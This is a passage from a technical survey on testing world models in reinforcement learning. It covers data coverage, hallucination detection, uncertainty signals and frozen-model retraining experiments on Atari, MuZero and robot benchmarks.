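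The objection is weaker when only colours change, because a red background hides nothing that a planner needs. But training data with only white backgrounds can't show that background colour is irrelevant, so the model's failure may be due more to a lack of variety in the data than to a poor learning method.

AnyGoal answers the objection by ruling out new values and new physics. For some of the contact variants, however, the training data may still not be enough to learn the true transition function. For example, the checks on Cube-Diagonal cover the gripper's angle and the cube's orientation separately, but a grasp depends on the angle between them. Nam and colleagues also describe the diagonal grip as a new kind of contact, so it is doubtful that this variant meets their sufficient condition for safe recombination. This criticism does not apply to Avoid-T, because the oracle models solved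 it after training on the same trajectories.

### Training data of different quality

Researchers can also keep the test fixed and change the training data. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with 23 reward-free datasets from two navigation environments, in which the agent is a point seen from above. It compares PLDM, which learns a latent world model and plans with it, to five methods that learn a policy without a world model.

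In one environment, the agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in the next room. Sobal and colleagues trained each method on 3 million good-quality transitions, and then on 3 million transitions from trajectories that never passed through the door.

| Method | Good data | No trajectory through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96% | 26% |
| GCIQL | 94% | 22% |
| CRL | 89% | 15% |
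| GCBC | 86% | 8% |
| PLDM (world model) | 80% | 34% |

The world model came last when the data was good. When the data had no door crossings, it beat four of the five other methods, but its success fell by more than half. The missing crossings did not affect HILP, which learns a space where the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and a policy that can move in any direction in that space. An agent can therefore combine separate pieces of experience without predicting the result of each action.

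The world model had a clearer advantage when data were scarce or poor. PLDM reached a success rate of almost 50% with only a few thousand transitions, fewer than any other method needed. As Sobal and colleagues replaced good trajectories with random ones, PLDM and HILP were the most robust. PLDM could also take on a new task without retraining. Sobal and colleagues made the agent avoid a location instead of going to it just by reversing the sign of the planner's cost.

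In the other environment, Sobal and colleagues trained the methods on trajectories from some maze layouts and tested whether they could reach goals in new layouts, which is a grade 4 change. Only PLDM did well. HILP, which had a perfect score in the two-room test, did poorly. Sobal and colleagues also trained the methods on five layouts and tested them on mazes that differed from those five to varying degrees, and PLDM again generalised best.

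Like Young and colleagues' grid world, the mazes suit a world model because the result of a move depends only on the agent's position, its action and the nearby walls. The overhead image shows all the walls, so nothing important is hidden. The agent also has no objects to push, so the mazes are more like AnyGoal's contact-free variants than the ones on which even the oracle models performed worse.

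## Studies of data coverage and prediction failure

A world model can also fail because its training data contain too little of what the test requires. Sobal and colleagues found this in a simple two-room environment, where success fell when the data contained no door crossings. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) study the problem in a video model that learns 200 tasks at once. They argue that hallucinations occur mainly where the training data are sparse, so researchers can predict where they will occur and prevent them by changing the data instead of the network.

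### Two hundred familiar tasks and ten new ones

Hansen and Wang's dataset, MMBench2, has 65,600 trajectories from 210 simulated tasks, or 427 hours of video with every action and reward recorded. The tasks include balancing a pole, moving objects with a robot arm and playing Atari games. Hansen and Wang trained on 200 of the tasks and held out ten, which they designed to test transfer. The data come from several behaviour policies: trained experts, experts with noisy or altered actions, random actions, no actions, and people at a keyboard. The policy often changes within an episode, so an expert may have to recover from a position reached by random actions.

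The model has 350 million parameters and largely follows the recipe of Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3. First, a tokenizer learns to compress each image into a code and reconstruct the image from it. Then, with the tokenizer frozen, a dynamics network learns to predict the next code from the earlier codes and the actions. For each prediction, the network starts from random noise and refines its estimate in several passes, much as DIAMOND does with frames.

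### Three kinds of failure

The tokenizer can make an error before the model predicts anything. Given a maze that was not in the training data, it may place the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a training maze. Every later prediction then starts from the wrong maze. Hansen and Wang call this perceptual hallucination.

In the second kind of failure, the dynamics network ignores the action, like the corridor model that always predicts a move of +0.9. To detect this, Hansen and Wang compute an action-shuffle ratio. They shuffle the actions among the examples in a batch and divide the model's one-step error with the shuffled actions by its error with the true ones. They count actions as ignored if the ratio is below 1.1. The corridor model would score exactly 1. As with AnyGoal's test of responses to actions, a low value doesn't prove an error.

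The third kind, scene divergence, appears over many steps, when a rollout predicts events that cannot happen. In Pong, for example, the model may predict that the ball teleports back into play after a point. Hansen and Wang compare each rollout with a forecast that repeats the last real frame. They measure accuracy as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by 10 decibels (dB) for each tenfold drop in squared pixel error. If the rollout is no more accurate than the repeated frame, they count the scene as diverged.

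### Warning signals that need no labels

Hansen and Wang propose three signals that a running model can compute without knowing the true outcome.

- **Round-trip residual.** The tokenizer decodes the predicted code into an image and encodes that image again. The signal is the distance between the two codes, ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖. A predicted code that corresponds to no normal image should change a lot on the way.
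- **Flow instability.** After each refinement pass, the dynamics network has an estimate of the final code. The signal measures how much that estimate still moves during the second half of the passes.
- **Variance between seeds.** The network makes the same prediction several times from different random noise, and the signal is the variance of the results.

In a random environment, the last signal would be high even for an accurate model.

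All three signals also rise when a lot is moving in the scene, whether or not the model is wrong. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each signal by scene motion, the typical change in the code from one step to the next. On 9,000 held-out sequences from the 200 training tasks, rollouts with higher adjusted signals tended to have less advantage over a repeated frame, with a rank correlation of about −0.80 for each signal.

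They also tested how well various measures identify the tasks in which the model fails. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen failing case above a randomly chosen non-failing one. Ranking cases at random would give a score of 0.5 on average.

| Measure | Actions ignored | Scene diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.89 | 0.92 |
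| Flow instability | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Variance between seeds | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Flow instability, not divided by motion | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours in the data | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Scene motion alone predicts divergence about as well as the signals do, probably because a repeated frame is hard to beat when almost nothing moves, so still scenes easily count as diverged. Dividing the signals by motion also raises them in those scenes, so part of the 0.80 correlation may come from scene motion affecting both the signal and the score. Scene motion can't explain the whole correlation, since flow instability predicts failure well above chance even when it isn't divided by motion.

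The two most direct measures of coverage, in the bottom two rows, are the worst predictors of divergence. The number of frames is a crude measure because frames vary little in a pendulum task but greatly in a dungeon game. Maps of four tasks support the coverage explanation better, because the round-trip residual was highest at the edges of the region that the training data covered. But walls and collisions are often at the edges, and they may be hard to predict however much data there is.

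### Sampling the tasks evenly

Changing the data is a stronger test than a correlation. Each training task has 260 episodes, but episodes last between 25 and 1,000 steps, so the 20 tasks with the most frames supply 26% of all frames and the 20 with the fewest supply 0.7%. Hansen and Wang trained the tokenizer and the dynamics network for another 30,000 steps each, sampling uniformly over tasks instead of frames for one or both. The table shows the change from the original model on held-out trajectories.

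| Even sampling for | Reconstruction | Action-shuffle ratio | Rollout, relative to a repeated frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer only | +0.46 dB | +0.02 | +0.42 dB |
| Dynamics network only | −0.01 dB | +0.27 | +0.68 dB |
| Both | +0.44 dB | +0.29 | +0.88 dB |

Because all three versions had the same amount of extra training, the differences between the rows come from the sampling. Training the tokenizer on evenly sampled tasks improved the images, and training the dynamics network that way improved the response to actions. All three warning signals also fell.

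The gains are modest, as an improvement of 0.88 dB lowers squared error by about 18%. Sampling evenly adds no new situations and only changes how often the model trains on each recorded one. If the reported averages count every task equally, part of the gain comes from training on the same mixture of tasks as the test.

### Poor images and some useful control

The evenly trained model reconstructed images at 17.2 dB on the ten new tasks and 38.2 dB on ten familiar tasks, so its squared error was more than a hundred times larger on the new tasks. Its rollouts were 12.5 dB worse than a repeated frame on the new tasks and 4.2 dB better on the familiar ones. Yet a planner that used the model to choose actions still beat random actions on the new tasks, scoring 0.276 against 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the familiar tasks, where the reconstructed images were near-perfect, the planner scored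 0.256 and random actions scored 0.083.

The model can still be useful for control even though its images are poor. PSNR counts every pixel equally, so a predicted maze with the wrong walls scores badly even if the agent and the goal are in the right places. The planner compares predicted rewards, which the model computes without generating an image, and an error that affects all candidate plans equally doesn't change their ranking. The planner also replans from a new observation every 16 steps. The action-shuffle ratio on the new tasks was 1.29, so the model's predictions still depended on the actions.

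Some of the agent's success may come from an imitation policy rather than from the world model's predictions. The planner starts its search from the actions of this policy, which imitates the training data and is guided by a written description of the task. The planner then tries only 32 action sequences in each of three rounds, far fewer than the AnyGoal planner, so the policy's actions could account for much of the score. Hansen and Wang do not report how well the policy performs without the planner.

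They then collected 50 trajectories for each of the ten new tasks and ten familiar ones, and trained the model further on this data. For the curiosity data, a planner searched for action sequences with a high predicted round-trip residual and carried them out, which led the agent to places where the model was likely to be wrong. The table shows the results on the new tasks. The first two columns give rollout accuracy relative to a repeated frame, on test trajectories from experts and from human players.

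| Source of the 50 trajectories | Expert test data | Human test data | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14.2 dB | −10.8 dB | 0.276 |
| No actions | −0.1 dB | +1.4 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +1.7 dB | +3.6 dB | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +2.7 dB | +3.4 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.6 dB | +3.0 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +2.2 dB | +5.6 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these | +3.4 dB | +4.6 dB | 0.390 |

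Even 50 trajectories without any actions improved the rollouts by more than 10 dB. Most of the improvement came from training the tokenizer. When Hansen and Wang trained only the dynamics network on the random trajectories, rollouts were still more than 11 dB worse than repeating a frame. The large deficit on new tasks was therefore mainly a failure to represent the scene, and is little evidence of whether the model could predict motion in it.

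The best data source depended on the test. Human play gave the best single-source result on human trajectories but did worse than expert data on expert trajectories. Random data beat expert data on the human trajectories, though it led to much lower control scores. A planner mostly needs accurate predictions along the path to a goal, and random actions may never get far along that path.

Training on random trajectories, or on trajectories with no actions, lowered control scores below the initial 0.276, although the images were far better. The scores are imprecise because each averages only three episodes per task. On the familiar tasks, training on all the data together gave a score of 0.308, lower than the 0.384 from human play alone. This is hard to explain except by chance or some interference between data sources. The difference between curiosity data (0.325) and expert data (0.362) is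 smaller and may be due to chance.

### Earlier uses of model uncertainty

Hansen and Wang's signals continue an older idea from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. A policy trained inside a model may exploit the model's errors, and no new data will correct them. MOPO, a method from 2020, therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty from the predicted reward. MOReL, from the same year, trains several models and treats a state as unknown if their predictions differ too much. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes both as responses to errors at the edge of the data's coverage. It also cites a later method, COMBO, whose developers found that uncertainty estimates can be unreliable enough to harm performance.

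Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, apply disagreement to agents that can still collect data. They add five small networks to DreamerV3, each of which predicts the code of the next image. The disagreement u between the five serves as an intrinsic reward, as it did for some of the virtual infants. It also filters the imagined rollouts from which the policy learns. Step t of a rollout counts as risky if

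uₜ > μₜ + 2σₜ

where μₜ and σₜ are the running mean and standard deviation of u at that depth. The agent discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its steps are risky.

Combining exploration and filtering raised the average reward in a driving simulator from 375 for DreamerV3 to 476, and each helped on its own. But Liu and colleagues don't report how often the discarded rollouts were wrong. The filter's threshold is also relative to the average disagreement at each step, so if nearly all rollouts are inaccurate by step 15, the filter still keeps most of them.

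### Detecting impossible states

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) directly tests the detection of hallucinations, defined as predicted states that the environment could not reach from the current state with the chosen action. The predicted state may be impossible under any action, as when a robot passes through a fridge, or possible only under a different action, as when the robot moves one tile left although the chosen action was a step right.

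MEND works with a frozen DINO-WM model. A separate network receives a real state and a noisy version of the state that followed it, and learns which way to move the noisy version to make it more plausible. When given one of DINO-WM's predictions, the network outputs a vector pointing towards the nearest plausible next state. A long vector suggests a hallucination. The prediction consists of codes for 196 image patches, so the vector also shows which patches are wrong, and moving the prediction slightly along it may correct them.

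MEND separated the more accurate half of predictions from the less accurate half with an AUROC of 0.80 in an environment with a wall and 0.69 in a maze. A simple statistical baseline scored 0.65 and 0.63. Because the split is at the median, half of all predictions count as hallucinations, however small their errors. MEND's corrections improved nearly every prediction, but reduced the error by only 6.4% in the environment with a wall and 3.0% in the maze.

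The arrow depends only on the current state and the predicted one, so it cannot be used to detect a prediction that is wrong for the action taken but right for another. Alrasheed and colleagues tried to catch such errors by inferring the action from the two states and comparing it with the action actually taken. This did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49. A model that ignores actions and always predicts the expert's usual next state would therefore be hard to detect with MEND, because that state is possible.

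### When the warning signals fail

An uncertainty signal can rank errors correctly and still badly understate their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined the released model of a four-legged robot, in which five predictors share most of one network. After 100 steps, the rank correlation between the predictors' disagreement and the true error was 0.90, but only 4.6% of true values fell within one predicted standard deviation of the forecast, instead of the expected 68% or so. One reason is that the software gives all five predictors their average prediction as the next input, so their separate errors do not build up. When Singh let each predictor run on its own outputs, that share rose to 33%. A good ranking can be enough for a filter that removes the worst rollouts, but a penalty also needs error estimates of roughly the right size.

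In image-based models, even the ranking can become unreliable over a long rollout. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied Dreamer-type models on four control tasks in *Biased Dreams*. They started 50-step rollouts from the states where an ensemble disagreed most. The disagreement soon fell to the level seen in familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The rollouts seemed to drift back to familiar regions. In the kitchen, a rollout might begin with a full mug by the fridge and slide into the usual trip along the north wall, with every step looking normal. The models also predicted too much reward, perhaps because the trained policy did well in the familiar regions.

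This is a problem for filters like Liu and colleagues', because a rollout that returns to familiar states passes the test. The drift may not dominate everywhere, since they found that average disagreement rose with rollout depth on all four of their benchmarks.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that how well disagreement among predictors indicates their error depends on where the test data come from. With five predictors for a simulated running robot, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 on data from a task policy but 0.03 on data from random actions, where a planner would most need a warning.

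### How far coverage explains the failures

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is inherently a matter of data coverage. Several other experiments that change the data support a causal role for coverage. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trained two copies of a model, each on the same 200 expert demonstrations plus 1,000 further episodes. The extra episodes for one copy came from an early version of a robot's policy that covered more situations, and those for the other came from the final, narrower version. With the same image encoder, the broader data led to lower prediction errors at every horizon on both tasks. The test episodes came from all versions of the policy, which probably favours broad data, but a planner also often needs predictions for a broad range of situations. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that a robot's video model predicted contact with unfamiliar objects better after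 training on a wider variety of other objects.

These results show that better coverage reduces errors, but not that poor coverage is their only cause or that changing the network would have helped less. Hansen and Wang would have had to train different networks on the same data to show that, and their main experiments all use one 350-million-parameter design.

Hansen and Wang compared their own tokenizer with four publicly available ones trained on far larger collections. Those four reconstructed images from the new tasks about as well as images from the familiar ones. The best of them, Wan 2.1, reached 36.6 dB on the new tasks, compared with about 17 dB for Hansen and Wang's tokenizer. A tokenizer can therefore reconstruct images from a task it wasn't trained on if it has learned from enough other images. This is still a kind of coverage, but of images in general rather than of the task's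 states and actions.

The amount of data matters as well as its spread. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* describes a model of a four-room grid whose predictions were almost unaffected by actions after training on 150 expert trajectories. After training on 300,000 trajectories from the same expert, its predictions reflected the effects of actions almost perfectly. Rare actions made up the same share of both datasets, but the larger one had about 2,000 times as many examples of them. This kind of failure fits the coverage explanation if coverage means the number of examples near a situation.

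Covering each factor separately isn't enough, as AnyGoal's contact tasks showed even with oracle states. The combinations of factors were rare in training, so poor coverage could still explain this result. It explains the Avoid-T results less well, because the oracle models solved that task after training on the same trajectories as the image-based models that failed. The unfamiliar images may count as another kind of coverage gap, but a better encoder would close it without new trajectories.

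Distance from the training data also predicts errors less well than the coverage explanation would suggest. In two further families of models, Vakalis found that disagreement had rank correlations with error of 0.78 and 0.42, compared with 0.52 and 0.14 for distance from the training data. When a running robot started from states that its task policy normally visits, three LeWorldModel networks mispredicted the effects of actions. Their predictions over five steps were worse than assuming that the actions had no effect, even though the robot's current speed could be read from the encoded images. Although the states were familiar, the tested actions may have been rare in them.

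A model's prediction error can differ greatly between nearby starting positions. *Where World Models Break* (2026) describes two valid starting positions close together in TwoRooms, with the same target. From one, the model's predictions of the agent's future position were off by an average of 13 pixels. From the other, the average error was 89 pixels, because the predicted agent stopped moving after a few steps. A probe could still read the position from the model's encoding to within two pixels. Sparse data doesn't obviously explain such a large difference between neighbouring points. The researchers searched for failures, so this example doesn't show how common they are.

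Better data coverage may not help when the planner causes the failure. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a LeWorldModel that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away in TwoRoom but only 26% of those 100 steps away. Of three saved versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions was the best at reaching distant goals. The researchers concluded that the model already contained the necessary information, but the planner's objective prevented its use.

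## Tests that freeze the model and hand it to a different policy

In agents that follow the Dyna pattern, the policy and the model train together, so the policy can settle into situations where the model is right. Suppose the kitchen model wrongly predicts that a mug on the edge of the table never falls. If the policy has learned to put mugs in the middle of the table, the mistake won't show up in the agent's score. This concern motivated *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka.

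Researchers can expose such mistakes by freezing the model and changing the policy. They can let a policy trained elsewhere act inside the model and check whether the predictions obey the environment's rules. Or they can train a new policy from scratch inside the model and then test it in the real environment. The environment stays the same, so these are grade 2 tests. Training a new policy is the harsher test because training pushes the policy toward high predicted reward, including where the model is wrong.

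In these tests, the policy usually chooses each action from the model's latest prediction instead of following a recording. A wrongly predicted frame can then lead to an unusual action, which takes the rollout further from the training data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this closed-loop evaluation in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* and write that many models that look strong when predicting from recorded histories get much worse under it.

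### Five Atari agents and an outside controller

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, ran both kinds of test on five agents: DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, STORM and Simulus. TWISTER and STORM predict latent states with a transformer, and Simulus turns each image into discrete tokens and predicts the next ones. In Pong, the agent moves one paddle against a computer-controlled opponent, and the first side to reach 21 points wins, so the return lies between −21 and 21. Lu and colleagues trained each agent on 100,000 steps of the real game and got scores comparable to the published ones.

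They then froze the five models and connected each to a controller that someone else had trained in real Pong with PPO, a common model-free algorithm. The controller saw only the frames that the model generated. The rollouts had looked consistent with the agents' original policies, but each model made errors with the outside controller. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's rollout, bounced off the paddle in an impossible way in TWISTER's, and reversed direction for no reason in Simulus's. The player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's rollout and did not respond properly to the actions in STORM's. Lu and colleagues chose these as typical examples, and the same failure can occur in several of the models.

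The difference between the two sets of rollouts is direct evidence that the model had errors that did not show up under the original policies. But the researchers judged the rollouts by eye and did not count the failures. The controller had also learned from real frames, so it may have reacted oddly to slightly blurred ones. That would make the test harder than a change of playing style alone.

### New policies trained only inside the frozen models

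For the second test, Lu and colleagues discarded each agent's policy and used the agent's usual learning procedure to train a new one only inside the frozen model, never in the real game. The table shows average returns over 20 games of real Pong.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
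| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Random button presses earn about −20.7, so the new DreamerV3 and STORM policies had learned nothing useful. DreamerV3's drop is the smallest only because its original policy was already losing. The returns of DIAMOND's new policy varied so much (standard deviation 12.6) that it must have won at least one of the 20 games.

Lu and colleagues repeated this test on all 26 games of a standard Atari benchmark. They left out DIAMOND, which takes about 17 days per game on a single graphics card. The new policy did worse than the original in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. Across the four agents, the new policy did worse in 93 of 104 comparisons, tied in four and did better in seven.

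This count treats small and large losses alike. The new Simulus policies kept at least 80% of the original raw score in ten games, including Breakout (138 points against 162), but in Kangaroo the score fell from 8,220 to 0. The new STORM policies scored exactly 0 in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random button presses earn more than 10,000 points. This may be because the STORM model responds poorly to actions, as it did in Pong, which would leave the new policies no basis for choosing one button over another.

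### How much a low return reveals about the model

Lu and colleagues trained each agent only once, so the standard deviations measure variation between games, not between training runs. Another run might have produced a better or worse model. Bad luck is unlikely to explain 93 losses out of 104, but the figure for any one agent in any one game is uncertain.

A low return also doesn't show how inaccurate the model is. A policy may exploit a few errors to reach an unrealistically high predicted reward, as the survey *World Models* (2026) describes. Suppose a Pong model is accurate except that it awards the player a point whenever the paddle rests in the bottom corner. Its prediction error on recorded games would be close to zero, because the paddle never rests there in those games. A new policy trained in the model would learn to keep the paddle in that corner, and it would lose the real game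 21–0, the worst possible score.

Anyone who wants to train policies inside a model needs to know about errors like this. But the retraining score understates how well a model predicts unfamiliar situations in general, because training steers the policy toward the model's worst errors. It would help to compare the new policy's return inside the model with its return in the real game. A high return inside and a low one outside would suggest that the policy exploited errors, whereas low returns in both would suggest that the model was too poor to learn from. Exploitation can't be the whole explanation, since the outside controller ran into the models' errors without being trained to find them.

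### Extra training on the ball

The ball takes up very few of the pixels in a Pong image, so a model can lose it with almost no effect on its average image error. Lu and colleagues added a term to the training loss that measures the error on the ball alone:

L = Σₚ mₚ(xₚ − x̂ₚ)² / max(1, Σₚ mₚ)

Here x is the true image, x̂ is the predicted image, and m is 1 for ball pixels and 0 for all others. Dividing by the number of ball pixels makes the term independent of the ball's size. An image-segmentation program located the ball in the training images.

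They trained all five types of model on the same recording of DIAMOND's training games. They then froze each model and trained a new policy on the images it generated, using the same learning procedure for all. They repeated the experiment with a recording of STORM's training games. The table shows the new policies' average return in real Pong over three training runs of each model.

| Model | DIAMOND's games: ordinary loss | DIAMOND's games: ball term added | STORM's games: ordinary loss | STORM's games: ball term added |
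|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 | −18.6 | −15.2 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 | −19.7 | −15.1 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 | −21.0 | −17.2 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The ball term helped four of the five models, but the table overstates the benefit. Lu and colleagues tried three weights for the term, and the table gives each model's result with whichever weight scored best on this same test. With the other two weights, DIAMOND scored −18.7 and −20.8 on its own games, well below the −9.6 it reached without the term.

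The source of the data mattered as much as the ball term. When trained on STORM's games instead of DIAMOND's, Simulus gained almost 18 points and the DIAMOND model lost about ten. These figures are rough because individual runs varied widely, but they suggest that no single recording is best for all models.

When the outside controller played inside the improved models, the rollouts of DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER also looked better. Simulus's rollouts did not clearly improve, probably because the ball term trained only the part that encodes images, not the part that predicts what happens next. STORM's main problem was its response to actions, which a clearer ball does not fix. Almost all the new policies still lost on average, and none came near a score of 21, so problems with the ball explain only part of the failure.

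### A model that helps only near the current policy

Lu and colleagues suggest that such weak models can train strong agents because each model acts mainly as a "local data augmentor". It supplies extra practice close to the situations that the current policy reaches and keeps training on new real data as the policy changes, so it does not have to be a reliable simulator elsewhere.

If this is right, an agent should do worse when its model stops updating during training, and worse still when the model stops earlier. Lu and colleagues trained each agent in Pong for 1.5 times the usual amount and froze its model after 50%, 75% or 100% of the usual amount. After the freeze, the policy kept learning and the agent kept collecting data.

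| Agent | Frozen at 50% | Frozen at 75% | Frozen at 100% | Never frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.0 |
| DIAMOND | 16.2 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 20.8 |
| TWISTER | 19.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 21.0 |
| Simulus | 20.5 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 14.8 |
| STORM | −7.2 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 20.4 |

The results are mixed. Freezing the model ruined DreamerV3's performance and harmed that of DIAMOND and TWISTER, but for these agents freezing early was no worse than freezing late. Simulus did better with a frozen model. Lu and colleagues describe STORM's behaviour as non-monotonic, although its final returns are in the order the explanation predicts. They conclude that continual updating accounts for part of the gap between agent and model.

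Comparing the 100% column with the retraining results gives stronger support for the idea that these models work locally. STORM's model was frozen at the end of the usual training, and its existing policy then trained for half as long again and finished at 20.0. A new policy trained from scratch in a frozen STORM model finished at −21.0. For Simulus, the figures are 18.9 and −11.6. Apparently, a policy that already plays well can keep training in a frozen model in which a new policy cannot learn the game. The comparison isn't exact, because the agents with existing policies also kept collecting real data.

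*Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a robot experiment consistent with this. The robot was trained to pull wooden blocks out of a tower without toppling it. The method returns to decision points in recorded attempts and tries other actions from there inside a video world model. A policy trained only to imitate demonstrations succeeded in 48.7% of attempts. Further training raised the rate to 64.7% with a frozen model and to 69.3% with a model that was regularly updated on real data. The frozen model helped, but the policy was already fairly competent and the searches started from situations that a robot had really faced. The advantage of updating was only seven attempts out of 150, which could be chance, though the average number of blocks removed in a row also rose from 1.9 to 2.6.

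Luo and colleagues point out that as a policy improves, it moves into states that the model has seen least. *ObsSpec* (2026) measured how this affects prediction, using a language-model agent that calls software tools and a world model that predicts the tools' outputs. The researchers froze one copy of the world model after 100 steps of policy training and kept updating another. The frozen copy's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points lower at step 200 and 9.1 points lower at step 500.

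### MuZero's model and unlikely moves

MuZero chooses moves by searching with its model, and its policy network steers the search towards moves it favours. Jinke He and colleagues measured how accurate the model is for other moves. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, and Lunar Lander, a landing game, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From a sample of states, they tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two, and compared the model's predicted reward with the reward the sequence earned. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. This pattern seemed to become clearer with training, perhaps because the agents' choices became more predictable.

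He and colleagues also saved models at different points in training and used them to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy the agent had when the model was saved. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models gave very inaccurate value estimates for the better policies that came later. An agent that plans with such a model may therefore pass over a better policy.

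To find out how much this hurts planning, they made the search treat all moves as equally promising at the outset. In Cart Pole, the search still worked somewhat, but far less well than the same search with the true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. When the policy network guided the search in Cart Pole, the simulated trajectories stayed closer to the agent's usual choices and the model's value errors were smaller. The policy network thus keeps the search where the model is more accurate. The unguided search in Lunar Lander was also difficult because it planned 128 steps ahead, while MuZero had trained on predictions of only ten steps.

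*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) added a decoder that turns MuZero's hidden states into images. The researchers trained agents on small-board Go, Gomoku and three Atari games, then gave the final models states from the agents' first games that a skilled player rarely reaches. The decoded images were worse than those for states from recent games. Bricks, ghosts and balls were blurred or missing in the Atari games, and blurry stones appeared in the wrong places in the board games. Errors also grew as the models predicted further ahead, especially for small moving objects. Some of these mistakes may come from the decoder. In Breakout, it failed to show the ball even before the model had predicted anything, yet the agent scored about 359 points.

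MuZero plays well despite these errors partly because its search averages many predicted values. In Go, overestimates and underestimates tended to cancel out. Larger searches improved play in both board games, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move.

In Gomoku, the first player to get five stones in a row wins, but MuZero's search sometimes continues past that point into positions that cannot occur in a real game. The decoded boards there were blurry because the model had never trained on such positions. Yet its estimate of who had won remained accurate for about ten more moves. The search needs the winner to choose a move, but it doesn't need the exact position of every stone.

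### A model trained on random movement

The Pong and MuZero models learned from data collected by trained policies. *Neural Motion Simulator* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the Pong study, instead trained its model, MoSim, on data from random actions. MoSim receives oracle states and predicts the positions and velocities of a simulated robot's joints. The general form of the equations of rigid-body motion is built into its network, which learns the rest from data.

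Hao and colleagues tested the models on trajectories from TD-MPC2, an agent that had supplied none of the training data. For Cheetah, a running robot, MoSim's squared error over 100 steps was 3.8 after training on random actions and 13.0 after training on DreamerV3's replay buffer. Over 16 steps, random actions gave the higher error, 5.6 compared with 3.9 for the replay buffer. For Reacher, an arm that moves to a target, random actions gave lower errors over both 16 and 100 steps.

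DreamerV3 also shows that an agent's return may be a poor guide to its model's accuracy under a different policy. When random actions moved the cheetah, DreamerV3's model had an error of 6.5 over 16 steps if trained on the agent's replay buffer, and 0.19 if trained on random data. An agent that has learned to run seldom needs to predict the effects of random actions.

Unlike the Atari models, frozen MoSim models could train new policies from scratch. On three control tasks, policies trained only inside the model scored almost as well in the real simulator as policies trained there. On Cheetah, a harder task, training stalled at a score of about 100 out of a possible 1,000 because the improving policy reached states too unlike the random training data. Short attempts were also an obstacle, since the model's predictions were stable for only about 100 steps, and the same learning algorithms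 also failed in the real simulator when each attempt was limited to 100 steps.

In another Cheetah experiment, the model predicted only one step ahead, starting each time from a recorded real state. The agent beat DreamerV3 within 500,000 steps when the model was regularly updated on new data, but when the model was never updated, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Hao and colleagues also tried a penalty for entering states unlike the training data. The penalty raised the best score and stopped the decline in training done wholly inside the model.

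### A fixed policy for every model

The return of a newly trained policy depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the model. The original design of WorldModelGym avoids this by giving every model the same policy, which Reka trains in the real environment and then freezes. The policy acts in the real environment but sees only the images the model predicts, and each action goes to both the environment and the model. If R₁ is the policy's average return when it sees real images and R₂ its return when it sees predicted ones, the score is R₂/R₁. In a random environment, even a perfect model's predictions would drift from what really happens, so the model receives the real observations at fixed intervals.

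In these tests, a model cannot benefit from a policy that has adapted to the model's errors. But a single policy reaches only some of the possible situations. A policy that needs little information from the images could also keep most of its return with a poor model.

By the time the leaderboard opened, on 28 July 2026, Reka had changed the test. The model now receives eight frames of history and five action sequences, of which four look alike and one is random. Reka has already run all five in the real environment. The model predicts the total reward of each, and the score depends on the true reward of the sequence with the highest prediction:

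regret = (best − chosen) / (best − worst)

In one example, where a robot arm has to press a button, the five sequences actually earn 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. A model that ranks the second sequence highest has a regret of (620 − 272)/(620 − 33), or 0.59. Choosing at random would give 0.58 on average, so a model with a regret well below 1 may still rank sequences no better than chance.

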